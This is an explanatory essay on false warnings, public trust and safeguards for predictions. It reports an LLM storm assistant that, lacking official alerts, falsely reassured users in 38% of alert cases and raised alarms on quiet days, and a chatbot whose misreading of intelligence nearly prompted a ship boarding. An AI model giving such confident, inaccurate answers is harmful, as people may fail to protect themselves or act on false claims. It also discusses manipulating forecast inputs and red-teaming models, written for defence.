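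This account comes from four anonymous sources, not all of whom vouched for every detail. CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), attributes the detail about armed personnel preparing to board to two of them, and the detail about planes in the air to one of those two and one other. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", though the second claim is a guess about how China would have reacted. A Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the account, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans and told the Spanish news agency that the department was committed to rigorous verification. The outline is believable and several people agree on it, but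 no public document or named witness supports it.

### Calm answers during a real warning

Many people now ask an AI assistant about the weather instead of checking official warnings. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) studied what happens when the assistant has no access to those warnings. He had been testing Stormwise, his own storm-preparedness assistant, in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. A version without access to official alerts told him that no alerts were active, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

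To find out how often this happens, he recorded real alerts for 61 American cities over four days in October 2026 and stored each case so he could replay it. The final set had 69 cases with an active alert, 32 with none, and 16 from cities abroad that the weather service does not cover. He ran every case through several versions of the assistant, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some versions received the headlines of the official alerts and some did not. Their instructions also differed, and one version that did not receive the headlines was told to admit that it could not see alerts and to refer users to official sources.

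Fadurudeen counted an answer as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a danger, but not if it only played the danger down. On quiet days he checked for the opposite error by counting the cases in which the assistant rated the danger above "none", or at "moderate" or worse.

| What the assistant had | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate alarm or worse on a quiet day |
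|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to admit it | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

Without alerts, the assistant wrongly reassured users in 38% of the 69 cases (95% confidence interval 27 to 50). It described conditions as calm or wrote that there was no immediate threat, but never repeated the flat denial from Tucson. In another 19 cases it discussed a different hazard from the one in the alert, so a user asking about a flood might have read about heat. Only 17 answers dealt properly with the right hazard.

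Telling the assistant to admit that it could not see alerts did not help. It admitted this in 12 answers but still reassured users in 31. The difference between 31 and 26 could easily be chance. An assistant that guesses from the season and the current weather also gives false alarms, and this one warned of at least moderate danger on almost half of the quiet days.

The alerts eliminated false reassurance, but did not by themselves prevent false alarms on quiet days. One sentence in the full instructions tells the assistant to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding only that sentence to the neutral instructions cut false alarms on quiet days from 28 to 10. Removing it from the full instructions made almost no difference, so something else in them, which Fadurudeen has not identified, also prevents false alarms.

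The rates are less certain than they look in the table. Fadurudeen built the system under test and labelled every answer himself, with no second reader. He first counted 6 of the full system's 66 answers as false reassurance, then drew up finer categories that reduced the count to 0. He discloses this, applied the new categories to every answer, and has released the labels for others to check. A simple text search he tried first missed 53 of the 57 cases of false reassurance he found by reading, so a company that relied on such a search would greatly underestimate the problem.

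The alerts were mostly mild. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so the set probably misses many short-lived warnings. It contains no alert at the highest severity and almost nothing on tornadoes, hurricanes or extreme heat. An assistant might notice a hurricane from current conditions alone, but a tornado gives much less notice, and a calm answer would be more dangerous there. The 38% applies only to an assistant without access to alerts, and many commercial assistants can search the web. The study included no users, so it can't show how many people would have stayed put because of a calm answer.

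The study also revealed, by accident, a risk similar to what happened in Hawaii. Fadurudeen thought the ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the data were real until he read an answer from the model that identified one as a test. The weather service marks its test messages, but Stormwise did not check for the mark and could have presented a test to users as a real warning. Graff recalls that a test of earthquake alerts also went wrong in 2023, when the MyShake app woke its users at 3:19 a.m., seven hours before the scheduled time. A spokesman blamed a mix-up over time zones.

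### What decided how long the errors lasted

The three false warnings differ in how long people had to act, and in how easily anyone could check them.

| | Hawaii, 2018 | ShakeAlert, 2025 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | An officer who mistook a drill for an attack | Faulty equipment and weak software safeguards | A chatbot's answer that an analyst passed on |
| Role of AI | None | None known | Identified the cargo and helped write the report |
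| Time to act | Minutes | Seconds | Not reported |
| Could recipients check? | Hardly | Easily near the epicentre, less so far away | Only with access to the underlying intelligence |
| Time to correction | 38 minutes | Several minutes | Not reported, but before anyone boarded |

A short deadline makes checking impossible but also limits the harm. Nobody in Carson City could have verified an earthquake in seven seconds, but a person who ducks under a table for nothing loses only a minute, though drivers or surgeons could lose more. By contrast, the planned boarding of the ship left enough time to check the report, and the harm from not checking could have been enormous.

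How soon people can tell that a warning was wrong depends on the event. People nearby know within a minute that a predicted earthquake hasn't arrived. People in Hawaii had to wait much longer before the missile's absence showed that the alert was false, and until then only the military could tell them. The ship's cargo was even harder to check from outside, because the surest way was to board the ship, the same action the report might lead to.

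Corrections can also be slow after officials know the truth. Hawaii's officials knew it within three minutes, and most of the delay came from working out how to say so. If the assistant gives a false reassurance, nobody may ever correct it, because only one user gets the answer and the weather service doesn't know about it. That user would have to come across the official alert some other way.

Recipients cannot tell an error from a forgery, so these accidents show fairly well what a falsified warning could cause before anyone discovered the forgery. In Hawaii, people reacted within minutes to a single message from a trusted channel. In the Middle East, if CNN's sources are right, soldiers and aircraft were ready to act on a claim that one analyst got from a chatbot.

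These accidents are a poor guide to how quickly a manipulation would end, because a manipulator would resist the correction. A superior embarrassed by the correction might resist it too, as happened with the NOAA statement on Hurricane Dorian. An attacker would also choose claims that are hard to check, such as what a ship is carrying, over claims that events soon disprove, such as a warning of an imminent earthquake.

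The check that saved the operation against the Chinese ship might not have worked against a deliberate deception. Officials traced the claim to the analyst's chatbot and found that it had misread the material. If someone had planted false information in the intelligence itself, the chatbot could have summarised it correctly, and its answer would have matched its sources when officials compared them.

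Accidents that became public are also not a fair sample of false predictions, because someone discovered each of them. Widespread false alarms are easy to discover, since thousands of people notice that nothing happened. A person whose assistant wrongly reassured them before a storm may never learn that there was a warning if they come through unharmed. If the storm does hurt them, investigators may not think to ask what the assistant said.

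## What do false alarms cost in later trust?

Officials withdrew Hawaii's missile alert and Nevada's earthquake alert, but a false warning may still do harm after it is corrected. People who have taken shelter for nothing may be slower to do so when the next warning is real. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this cry-wolf effect in the laboratory and published a book about it in 1984. According to the magazine Nautilus, he threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them. Each false alarm made the warnings less believable.

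Researchers disagree about whether false alarms reduce later trust outside the laboratory, partly because people ignore warnings for many other reasons. LeClerc's 2014 doctoral thesis in psychology, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that about 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory orders to evacuate before Hurricane Ike in 2008, although officials warned them of "certain death". People who stay behind mention the cost of travel, dangerous roads and the risk of looting, as well as doubts about the warning.

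### Tornado deaths and false alarms

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between tornadoes, they found more casualties in parts of the country with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the typical gap between a place and the average, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also estimated that false alarms add about as many casualties as longer notice prevents, so the weather service could not reduce deaths simply by warning more readily or less readily.

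For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents by telephone. People in counties where a higher share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to respond to warnings, but they did not think their county's warnings were wrong more often. Interviewees also meant very different things by "false alarm". For example, if a tornado touches down ten miles away, residents may disagree about whether the warning was false.

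Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

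Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, review two more surveys. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found a cry-wolf effect from long-term records of false alarms but no clear effect from recent ones. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 students and found that the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each percentage point increase in a student's estimate of the false-alarm ratio. At that rate, if 70% of students would shelter, raising their estimates by 20 points would lower that share to about 66%.

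| Study | Evidence | Where the actual ratio was higher | Where people thought it was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualty records | More deaths and injuries | Not studied |
| Trainor and colleagues | Telephone interviews | Weaker response | No clear effect |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Online survey | Weaker response, in long-term data only | Less trust, weaker stated response |
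| Jauernic and van den Broeke | Online survey of students | Not studied | Lower odds of sheltering |
| Lim and colleagues | Four surveys | No clear effect | More protective action |

Sample size probably does not explain the conflict between the casualty records and the work of Lim and colleagues. If 60 of every 100 people shelter after a warning, and sheltering cuts the risk of death by 80%, then eight fewer people sheltering would raise deaths by 12%, and 19 fewer would raise them by 29%. Surveys of more than 4,000 people should detect either drop, unless false alarm ratios vary much less within the Southeast than across the country.

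How a study measures behaviour may matter more. People tend to overstate how responsibly they would behave, and may do so equally in counties with good and bad false-alarm records. Casualty records avoid that problem because they reflect what people did. But they can mislead too, because the places with the most false alarms may be dangerous for reasons that Simmons and Sutter did not measure. The interviews by Trainor and colleagues leave the same doubt. If residents do not know that their county's false-alarm ratio is high, either they have learned to respond slowly without realising it, or something else about those counties explains their behaviour.

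Better evidence would record what people do after each warning. In Ukraine, researchers used location data from 17 million phones, about 60% of the connected population, to track how people responded to more than 3,000 air alerts. One of their questions was whether response times changed as the war went on, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023). Nobody appears to have tracked responses to tornado warnings on that scale.

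### Salting roads in a laboratory

An experiment can change the false alarm ratio while keeping everything else the same. In LeClerc's study, 388 students at the University of Washington each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, the student could pay $1,000 for salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

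Most students received advice from a computer program. LeClerc changed the number of false alarms by varying the chance of freezing at which the program recommended salt. Trust is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 6. The compliance score compares how often students did what the program advised with how often students without advice made the same choices, so a score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

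| Program advised salt at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% or more | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% or more | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% or more | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the program least when it gave the most false alarms, and they followed it less then than at the 20% and 30% settings. But among students who saw only the advice, LeClerc found no significant difference between those two middle settings in trust, compliance or decision quality.

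Both sides of the dispute can cite this experiment. The researchers call it the first controlled evidence of a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). The published paper, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, gives more weight to the finding that slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference, and Sawada and colleagues list it as evidence against the effect. The two readings are compatible because extra false alarms did some damage at the highest rates tested, but the range of rates was narrow, and even the most cautious program was wrong more than half the time when it recommended salt.

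Showing students the chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. With the program set at 20%, showing the chance cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991. Raising the setting to 30% without showing the chance saved only $16, which could be luck. But in the road-salting experiments, when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. This may be because a one-in-five chance sounds too small to act on.

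A second laboratory study suggests why bare warnings lose credibility faster. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied but averaged 50%. When protection cost 75 tokens, it was sensible to take the risk by default, and a forecast was useful mainly for showing when to pay instead. In those cases, players paid 88% of the time when the forecast gave a high enough probability of loss, 62% when it only advised them to pay, and 82% when it did both.

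Across the study, each earlier wrong forecast cut a player's odds of breaking the habit by about 5% if the forecast included a probability, and by about 9% if it was only a recommendation. Wrong forecasts did not make players less likely to follow advice that agreed with their habit. Bolton and Katok infer that people who lose faith in a forecast go back to what they would have done without one. If that holds outside the laboratory, false alarms matter most where people's habit is to stay put, as it is for most people facing an evacuation.

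### One false earthquake and eight false floods

Researchers were able to study a public warning system after a single false alarm in Israel. On 26 October 2024, the Israeli army blew up an underground Hezbollah facility in southern Lebanon with about 370 tonnes of explosive, a blast equivalent to a magnitude 3.6 earthquake. Four seconds later, Israel's automatic warning system, Truaa, classified it as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and placed it about 25 km from the true location, according to a conference poster, *Early-warning alert in Israel due to a 370 T explosion* (2025). The system sends alerts for magnitudes above 4.5, so phones sounded up to 94 km away.

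In *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people shortly after Israel's first public earthquake warning, which more than a million people received. The alert reached only part of the country, so the researchers could compare people who received it with people who did not. Most people remained willing to follow warnings, tolerated false ones, and still wanted alerts even for earthquakes they would feel but that would do no damage. In a related study, *Public preferences and expectations from an earthquake early warning alert*, the same team found that people still preferred fast alerts to more certain ones, as they had in 2022 and 2023.

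People were clearly less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. By then Israelis had lived through a year of almost daily missile alerts, many of them real, so a false one may have seemed an acceptable part of being protected. Few had ever needed an earthquake warning. The survey measured what people said after one mistake, when obeying meant a few moments of inconvenience. It is therefore good evidence that one false alarm need not destroy trust, but much weaker evidence about repeated ones.

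Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, has had repeated false alarms about the Tolt Dam, which is upstream and owned by the city of Seattle. Nautilus reports that on a Tuesday in July 2020, a crew working on the warning system mistakenly set off the siren and a recorded message that the dam had failed. Residents had learned to ignore the weekly test at noon on Wednesdays and to head for higher ground if the siren sounded at any other time. They filled the roads out of town. A horse trailer jackknifed and blocked one road, and a resident, Collienne Becker, turned back and waited at home for the flood.

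Seven more false alarms followed by the spring of 2024. The mayor, Jim Ribail, said that he drove to the evacuation site whenever the alarm sounded and nobody else came, presumably referring to the later alarms, since he was out of town for the first. Becker said that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew this was probably the wrong decision. But the director of the local senior centre said her staff understood the evacuation procedure better than before.

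This is testimony from a few people, not a survey, and residents may have checked the news quickly and had good reason to stay. Still, the change from full roads to an empty evacuation site is hard to explain without some loss of trust. The cry-wolf effect should be stronger in Carnation than in the tornado surveys for two reasons. Carnation's residents had heard eight alarms and seen no flood, while Americans in tornado country see some of their warnings come true. Carnation's residents also had to leave town to obey, while obeying a tornado warning usually means going to the basement.

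### A model of trust that rises and falls

Sawada and colleagues built a mathematical model of how trust changes over time, using flood warnings as their example. Each year a river may flood, and the forecaster issues a warning if the estimated chance of a flood is above a chosen level. Trust, *T*, changes according to the result:

- After a correct warning, *T* rises by *τ*₁.
- After a missed flood, *T* falls by *τ*₂.
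- After a false alarm, *T* falls by *τ*₃.
- After a quiet year with no warning, *T* stays the same.

In their basic version all three steps are 0.1. A second quantity, *E*, stands for the community's memory of floods. It rises after flood damage and fades by 2.8% in each year without any. Preparedness is the average of the two, *P* = (*E* + *T*)/2. When a flood arrives after a warning, the damage is

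*D* = *D*₀ × 0.2^*P*,

where *D*₀ is the damage that the same flood would do without a warning. A fully prepared town, with *P* = 1, suffers a fifth of that damage, and a town with *P* = 0 suffers all of it.

Suppose trust is 0.8 and memory is 0.2. Preparedness is then 0.5, and a flood after a warning does 45% of the damage it would do without one. If the forecaster issues false alarms in each of the next four years, trust falls to 0.4 and memory fades to about 0.18. Preparedness drops to 0.29, and the same flood, after an equally accurate warning, does 63% of the damage it would do without one. In one of the researchers' simulations, a run of false alarms over about a decade made a severe flood some years later more destructive in this way.

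In the model, a forecaster should avoid false alarms even when protection costs nothing, because each one weakens the response to the next real flood. This matters most in places with high levees, where floods are so rare that people forget them and the forecaster has few chances to regain trust. The problem persists as forecasts become more accurate, and the best warning level then depends more on whether false alarms or missed floods damage trust more.

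Nobody knows how large the steps are, and Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support this part of the model. The basic version, which makes the steps equal, cannot be right for tornado warnings. In that version, trust falls whenever fewer than half of the warnings are correct, and American targets allow up to 71% to be false alarms. At that ratio, even ignoring missed tornadoes, trust would hold steady only if a false alarm lowered it by no more than about 0.4 times as much as a correct warning raised it. Yet in YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a poll of 1,100 American adults, 69% rated the National Weather Service as trustworthy or very trustworthy and only 3% as untrustworthy. That rating probably also reflects thousands of correct everyday forecasts, which the model leaves out.

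The model may also misrepresent missed events. In it, a miss lowers trust, which weakens the response to later warnings, although the flood itself strengthens memory. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) in which players paid for protection over ten seasons. Players whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than players with more accurate forecasts. Players whose forecasts often missed bad seasons spent more, whether or not they were warned, because they had stopped believing reassuring forecasts.

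### How fabricated warnings weaken real ones

Someone who can issue fake warnings could exploit the cry-wolf effect. Suppose a weather service issues 100 warnings and the event follows 25 of them, so the chance of the event after a warning is 25%. If someone adds 50 fake warnings that look the same, the chance falls to 25 in 150, or about 17%. A household that acts only when the chance is at least 20% would have been right to act on every warning before the fakes were added, but it is now right to ignore them all, including the 25 that the event follows.

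With *h* real events among *N* warnings, the number of fabricated warnings needed to bring the chance down to a threshold *q* is

*n* = *h*/*q* − *N*.

For the household with a 20% threshold, *n* is 25, so the 26th fabricated warning changes its decision. Changing the decision of a household with a 10% threshold takes more than 150 fabricated warnings. In a small campaign, people for whom protection is expensive compared with the loss it prevents would therefore stop responding first, while those with the lowest thresholds would keep responding.

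The fabricated warnings harm a household even if it keeps obeying. Suppose protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50, so acting on a warning is worthwhile only if the chance of the event is above 20%. Before the fabrications, acting on all 100 warnings cost 1,000 and saved 1,250. Afterwards, acting on all 150 costs 1,500 and still saves only 1,250. The household is now worse off than it would be with no warning service, although the service's own forecasts are unchanged and fairly good.

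This calculation assumes that people know what a warning means, and the tornado studies suggest that they don't. They would learn slowly from experience, because a household would need to see about 90 warnings to tell a 25% success rate from a 17% one with reasonable confidence. At three warnings a year, that would take 30 years. Fabricated warnings would probably have a faster effect if the numbers became public, or if the warnings came in a burst, as the Carnation sirens did.

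Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, studied a case in which people do understand the issuer's habits. An authority receives a signal, such as a reading from a smoke detector, and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees only the order. Leaving is worthwhile if the chance of a real threat, given the order, is at least

*w* / ((1 − *p*)*d*),

where *w* is the cost of leaving, *d* is the harm from the threat, and *p* is the chance of suffering that harm even after leaving. This is the cost-loss rule with an allowance for protection that sometimes fails.

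Suppose real threats occur 5% of the time and the signal is right 90% of the time. If the authority orders an evacuation only when the signal shows a threat, there is a 32% chance that the danger is real when people receive an order. If it also orders one a fifth of the time when the signal shows no threat, perhaps as a drill, that chance falls to about 15%. Someone who evacuates only when the chance of danger is at least 20% would obey in the first case and stay in the second. Rigos and colleagues conclude that authorities should announce drills in advance and improve their detection of threats. An announced drill doesn't weaken later orders because people can tell it apart from a real evacuation.

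### Do people forgive a mistake more readily than a lie?

The evidence on false alarms mostly concerns honest errors. Tornado forecasters do their best, LeClerc's program followed a fixed rule, and the Israeli system mistook an explosion for an earthquake. The Hawaii alert was also a mistake. Afterward, some residents told researchers they would be readier to take precautions next time, and at least one said they could never trust the agency again. To find out whether manipulation does more damage, researchers would have to compare how people respond after the same false warning when some believe it was an accident and others believe it was deliberate. None of these studies made that comparison, so the common belief that a lie damages trust more than an honest error rests here on reasoning and indirect evidence.

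An exposed lie may damage trust more than an honest error, partly because it changes what people expect next. If a service with 25 real events in 100 warnings admits to one faulty alert, the chance that its next warning is real stays at about 25%. If people learn instead that someone fabricated a warning, they may suspect more fabrications. If they come to expect one fabricated warning for every three honest ones, that chance falls to about 19%, and the household with a 20% threshold stops responding after a single exposed lie.

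Bolton and Katok offer some indirect support. They think false alarms do more damage when people perceive a wider gap between the certainty a forecast expresses and the real uncertainty. People would presumably see a wider gap if they caught a forecaster lying about a probability than if the forecaster had given an honest estimate. Bolton and Katok also found that telling players how the program worked out its recommendations did little to prevent the loss of trust. This suggests that an issuer may struggle to limit the damage from a false alarm by explaining it, though explaining a method is different from explaining a mistake.

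Later trust also depends on who lied and whether anyone finds out. If an outsider forges an alert, people may forgive the agency or blame it for poor security. If the agency shaded a forecast to please a politician, it can't reassure people by promising to repair a faulty sensor or change a password. If nobody discovers the manipulation, people will count the false warning as an ordinary error, so an attacker who wants to discredit an agency may do better by staying hidden.

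### Trust in AI forecasts, and too much trust

Weather services are adding AI to their forecasts, but the public has less confidence in it than in existing methods. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, surveyed more than 6,000 UK adults and published the results in August 2026. According to its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, about 80% would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI forecasts. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that 30% were "very confident" in established methods and 11% in AI.

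Much of this gap seems to reflect unfamiliarity more than distrust. In *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, the Met Office notes that about a fifth of people did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with under 1% for physics-based ones. The Met Office does not yet publish forecasts made only by AI, so people were judging something they had hardly seen. YouGov's American poll asked a different question and found less doubt about computers than the British figures might suggest. In that poll, 28% thought human meteorologists were more reliable than algorithms, 5% thought the reverse, and 45% rated them equal.

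The survey did not test how people would react to a false alarm from an AI model, but weak opinions usually change faster than strong ones. Suppose one person has seen 100 forecasts from a familiar source, and 80 were right. One more error lowers the success rate from 80% to 79%. If another person has seen only five AI forecasts, and four were right, one more error lowers the rate from 80% to 67%. A few early mistakes or fabrications could therefore reduce trust in an AI forecaster far more than in an established one. Early successes could raise trust just as quickly.

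Trust in warnings can sometimes be a greater danger than distrust. After the Met Office's red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people in the area said they had known about it, and 97% of those said they had acted. If those answers are accurate, about 93% of people there acted on the warning. That response protects people when the heat is real, but a fabricated red warning might get almost as many people to act the first time. In Carnation in July 2020, enough people believed the false siren to jam the roads, and Becker drove home in the wrong lane to get past the queue.

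People can also trust reassurance too much. Rigos and colleagues recall that workers in the World Trade Center were told to stay in the building during the attack of 11 September 2001, and survivors' accounts show that ignoring such an instruction can save a life.

In LeClerc's experiment, the program that advised salt only when the chance of freezing was at least 40% missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, yet students trusted it at least as much as the one that missed two. He suggests that wishful thinking may explain this preference for fewer false alarms. An issuer that wants to look reliable could therefore gain trust by warning too rarely, and someone who suppresses warnings may lose less trust than someone who fabricates them. This advantage probably lasts only until people notice the missed events. LeClerc's students followed the program that warned least often no more than they would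 have without any advice, and the players in the seasonal game stopped believing safe forecasts after those forecasts had proved wrong.

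## Which safeguards protect predictions and the trust placed in them?

Someone can interfere with a prediction at any point between the instruments that supply its data and the people who act on it, so the issuer needs safeguards at every point. Most safeguards have a drawback, usually a loss of speed, forecast skill or openness.

### Guarding the measurements

An attacker who has worked out the ideal false readings still has to get them into the forecasting system, so ordinary computer security provides much of the protection. Mahendran and colleagues point out that even the published attack on GenCast would usually require a security breach. ECMWF divides its data-centre networks into zones to monitor and control traffic between them, including traffic from outside cloud companies. The white paper also recommends strict access control and encrypted processing of satellite data.

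These safeguards do not protect a thermometer beside a runway. A weather service can fence off and film the station, but automatically comparing each reading with those from nearby stations as it arrives is probably more useful. At Charles de Gaulle, no other station in the area recorded the temperature jumps, so this check could have raised an alarm the same evening.

Small changes at many stations are harder to catch. Suppose someone raises the readings at 100 stations by 0.5 °C each, and each station's ordinary error is about 1 °C. No single reading looks odd. But if the ordinary errors are unrelated, they average out to about 0.1 °C over 100 stations, so a shared shift of 0.5 °C stands out in the average. Because the altered stations agree with each other, the service has to compare their average with a source the attacker hasn't altered, such as satellite data or the latest short-range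 forecast. An attacker can defeat this check by raising some readings and lowering others so that the changes cancel out in the average.

Mahendran and colleagues list other checks a centre can run, including testing whether the overall spread of incoming values has changed, looking for outliers and gaps, and comparing each station with the conditions around it. They accept that a carefully made attack could pass, and the detectors in the laboratory studies missed most of the smallest changes. Each check still narrows the set of false readings an attacker can use, but stricter checks also reject more genuine extreme readings.

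Forecasters can also use explanation methods to see which inputs drove a surprising forecast. These methods take a lot of computation on large weather models, however, and a tiny change in the data can alter the explanation while the forecast stays the same. Attackers can also try to change the forecast while keeping its explanation normal, so a normal explanation is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

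### Hardening the model

Developers often defend image-recognition systems with adversarial training. They compute altered inputs that fool the model, add them to the training data with the correct answers, and retrain the model. For example, if a printed T-shirt stops a car's camera from detecting a pedestrian, developers can add pictures of people in such T-shirts, labelled as people.

Training a model to ignore small changes to its input suits weather forecasting less well than recognising people in images, because the correct forecast is often unclear. A person is still a person whatever T-shirt they wear, but a small change in today's atmosphere can decide whether a storm forms, so the model may learn to ignore changes that matter. Mahendran and colleagues warn that such training tends to make forecasts worse and less confident, and takes a great deal of computing. They recommend it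 only for cases where a small change to the input greatly alters the forecast but should not. A forecasting centre could find these cases by giving the same altered map to a physics-based model and looking for large disagreements between the two forecasts.

A centre that adopts adversarial training accepts worse forecasts every day to protect against an attack that nobody has yet documented on a working system. Running a physics-based model alongside the AI avoids this loss of accuracy. An attacker could in principle mislead a physics-based model too, but Mahendran and colleagues consider the computing time needed to find the right changes prohibitive. ECMWF already runs both kinds of model. A weather service with a smaller budget might switch off its physics-based model because the AI is cheaper and more accurate, and so lose its best independent check.

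Red-teaming, in which an organisation asks its own testers to attack it, can find weaknesses before outsiders do. It matters more for predictive models because researchers have no standard benchmarks for how well a model resists false inputs or corrupted training data, and international standards barely cover the subject. The laboratory attacks on weather models altered forecasts but did not test how people would respond, so nobody knows how often a duty forecaster would believe an altered forecast. A red team could find out by inserting some into a training exercise. The exercise would have to stay well away from the public alert system, since Hawaii's missile alert began as a drill.

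Keeping models and data secret is another possible defence, but it makes flaws harder for outside researchers to find as well as making attacks harder to plan. The researchers who attacked GenCast could do so because Google DeepMind had published it. Mahendran and colleagues note that openness is a guiding principle in the weather field. Keeping the models open and the live data secure seems the better compromise, because attackers gain little from knowing how a model works if they can't reach its inputs.

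### How much checking a deadline allows

A human forecaster who can overrule the model is a strong safeguard for hurricane predictions, which leave days for review, but no safeguard for earthquake alerts, which leave only seconds. An earthquake's damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km a second, so if a phone alert arrives six seconds after the earthquake begins, the waves have already reached everyone within about 21 km. Four more seconds of checking would extend that radius to 35 km and nearly triple the area where the alert comes too late, which is also where the shaking is worst.

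The cost-loss rule can be extended to show when an extra check is worth the delay. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is right, *C* the cost of protection and *L* the loss that prompt protection avoids. Suppose the check stops a share *f* of the false warnings, while the delay wastes a share *d* of *L* whenever the danger is real. Waiting pays if

(1 − *p*) × *f* × *C* > *p* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose an evacuation costs 10 and avoids a loss of 100, and only 20 of every 100 warnings are right. If a day of checking stops half of the 80 false warnings, it saves 400. If it also wastes 5% of the benefit in the 20 real cases, it loses 100, so the issuer should wait. For an earthquake, taking cover might cost 1 and avoid a loss of 50, and perhaps 90 of every 100 alerts are right. A check that stopped all ten false alerts would save 10, but if the delay wasted a fifth of the benefit in the other 90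 cases, it would lose 900. *C* should also include the trust lost with each false alarm, which nobody can measure well. In the earthquake example, though, a false alarm would have to cost more than 90 times as much as taking cover for waiting to be worthwhile.

USGS made the same choice after the false alert in Nevada. It is changing how its software recognises false signals but keeping the requirement for extremely rapid detection. Slow checks can still help a fast system if operators do them in advance, for example by giving stations separate power supplies and communication links so that one fault can't corrupt several at once.

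| Prediction | Time to act | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert | Seconds | Automatic agreement between stations that fail independently |
| Tornado warning | Minutes | A forecaster compares radar with spotters' reports |
| Hurricane forecast | Days | Several models, aircraft data and a team of forecasters |
| School dropout score | Months or years | A trial of whether the score helps pupils |

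### Keeping the issuer honest

Good data and a sound model do not help if the issuer profits from a false forecast. CFTC (2026), a proposal from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of prediction markets, describes a useful precedent. In 2010 the commission approved contracts that paid according to a film's opening-weekend takings, partly because an independent company with a reason to be accurate would collect the figures. Studios that traded on their own films had to set up internal barriers against sharing information, and staff who compiled the figures could not trade. Anyone who held a large position and controlled a film's marketing budget or release date had to tell the exchange about those decisions. Congress banned such contracts a few weeks later, but the safeguards would suit a weather office whose forecasts decide bets.

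An agency that is independent of gamblers can still be pressured by its own superiors. In the Dorian case, investigators sided with the forecasters and found that NOAA's leaders had broken the agency's integrity policy, but only the following year. Publishing the forecasters' reasoning alongside each forecast offers faster protection. The National Hurricane Center does this with every advisory, so an official who wanted to distort the forecast would also have to change the explanation or leave a visible mismatch.

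People who rely on a single official source for warnings need a way to tell its genuine alerts from forged ones. In 2017 someone used a radio signal to set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas shortly before midnight. American emergency managers now digitally sign their phone and broadcast alerts, so the federal gateway that distributes them can reject messages from unauthorized senders. But a siren's sound can't carry a signature for listeners to check.

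Authentication proves who sent a message but not that it is true. Hawaii's false missile alert would have passed any authentication check because an authorised officer sent it from the right computer. The state responded by requiring a second person to approve each alert. That would delay each alert by a few seconds and stop one careless or malicious officer, but it would not stop two people who had both heard the same misleading recording.

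Published records that compare predictions with outcomes let outsiders judge an issuer over time. ShakeAlert automatically publishes a summary of every earthquake it estimates at magnitude 3.5 or more, comparing its first estimates of place, size and shaking with later measurements. The summaries cover only earthquakes the system detected, so readers can't use them to count the ones it missed. A complete record would also list misses and false alarms.

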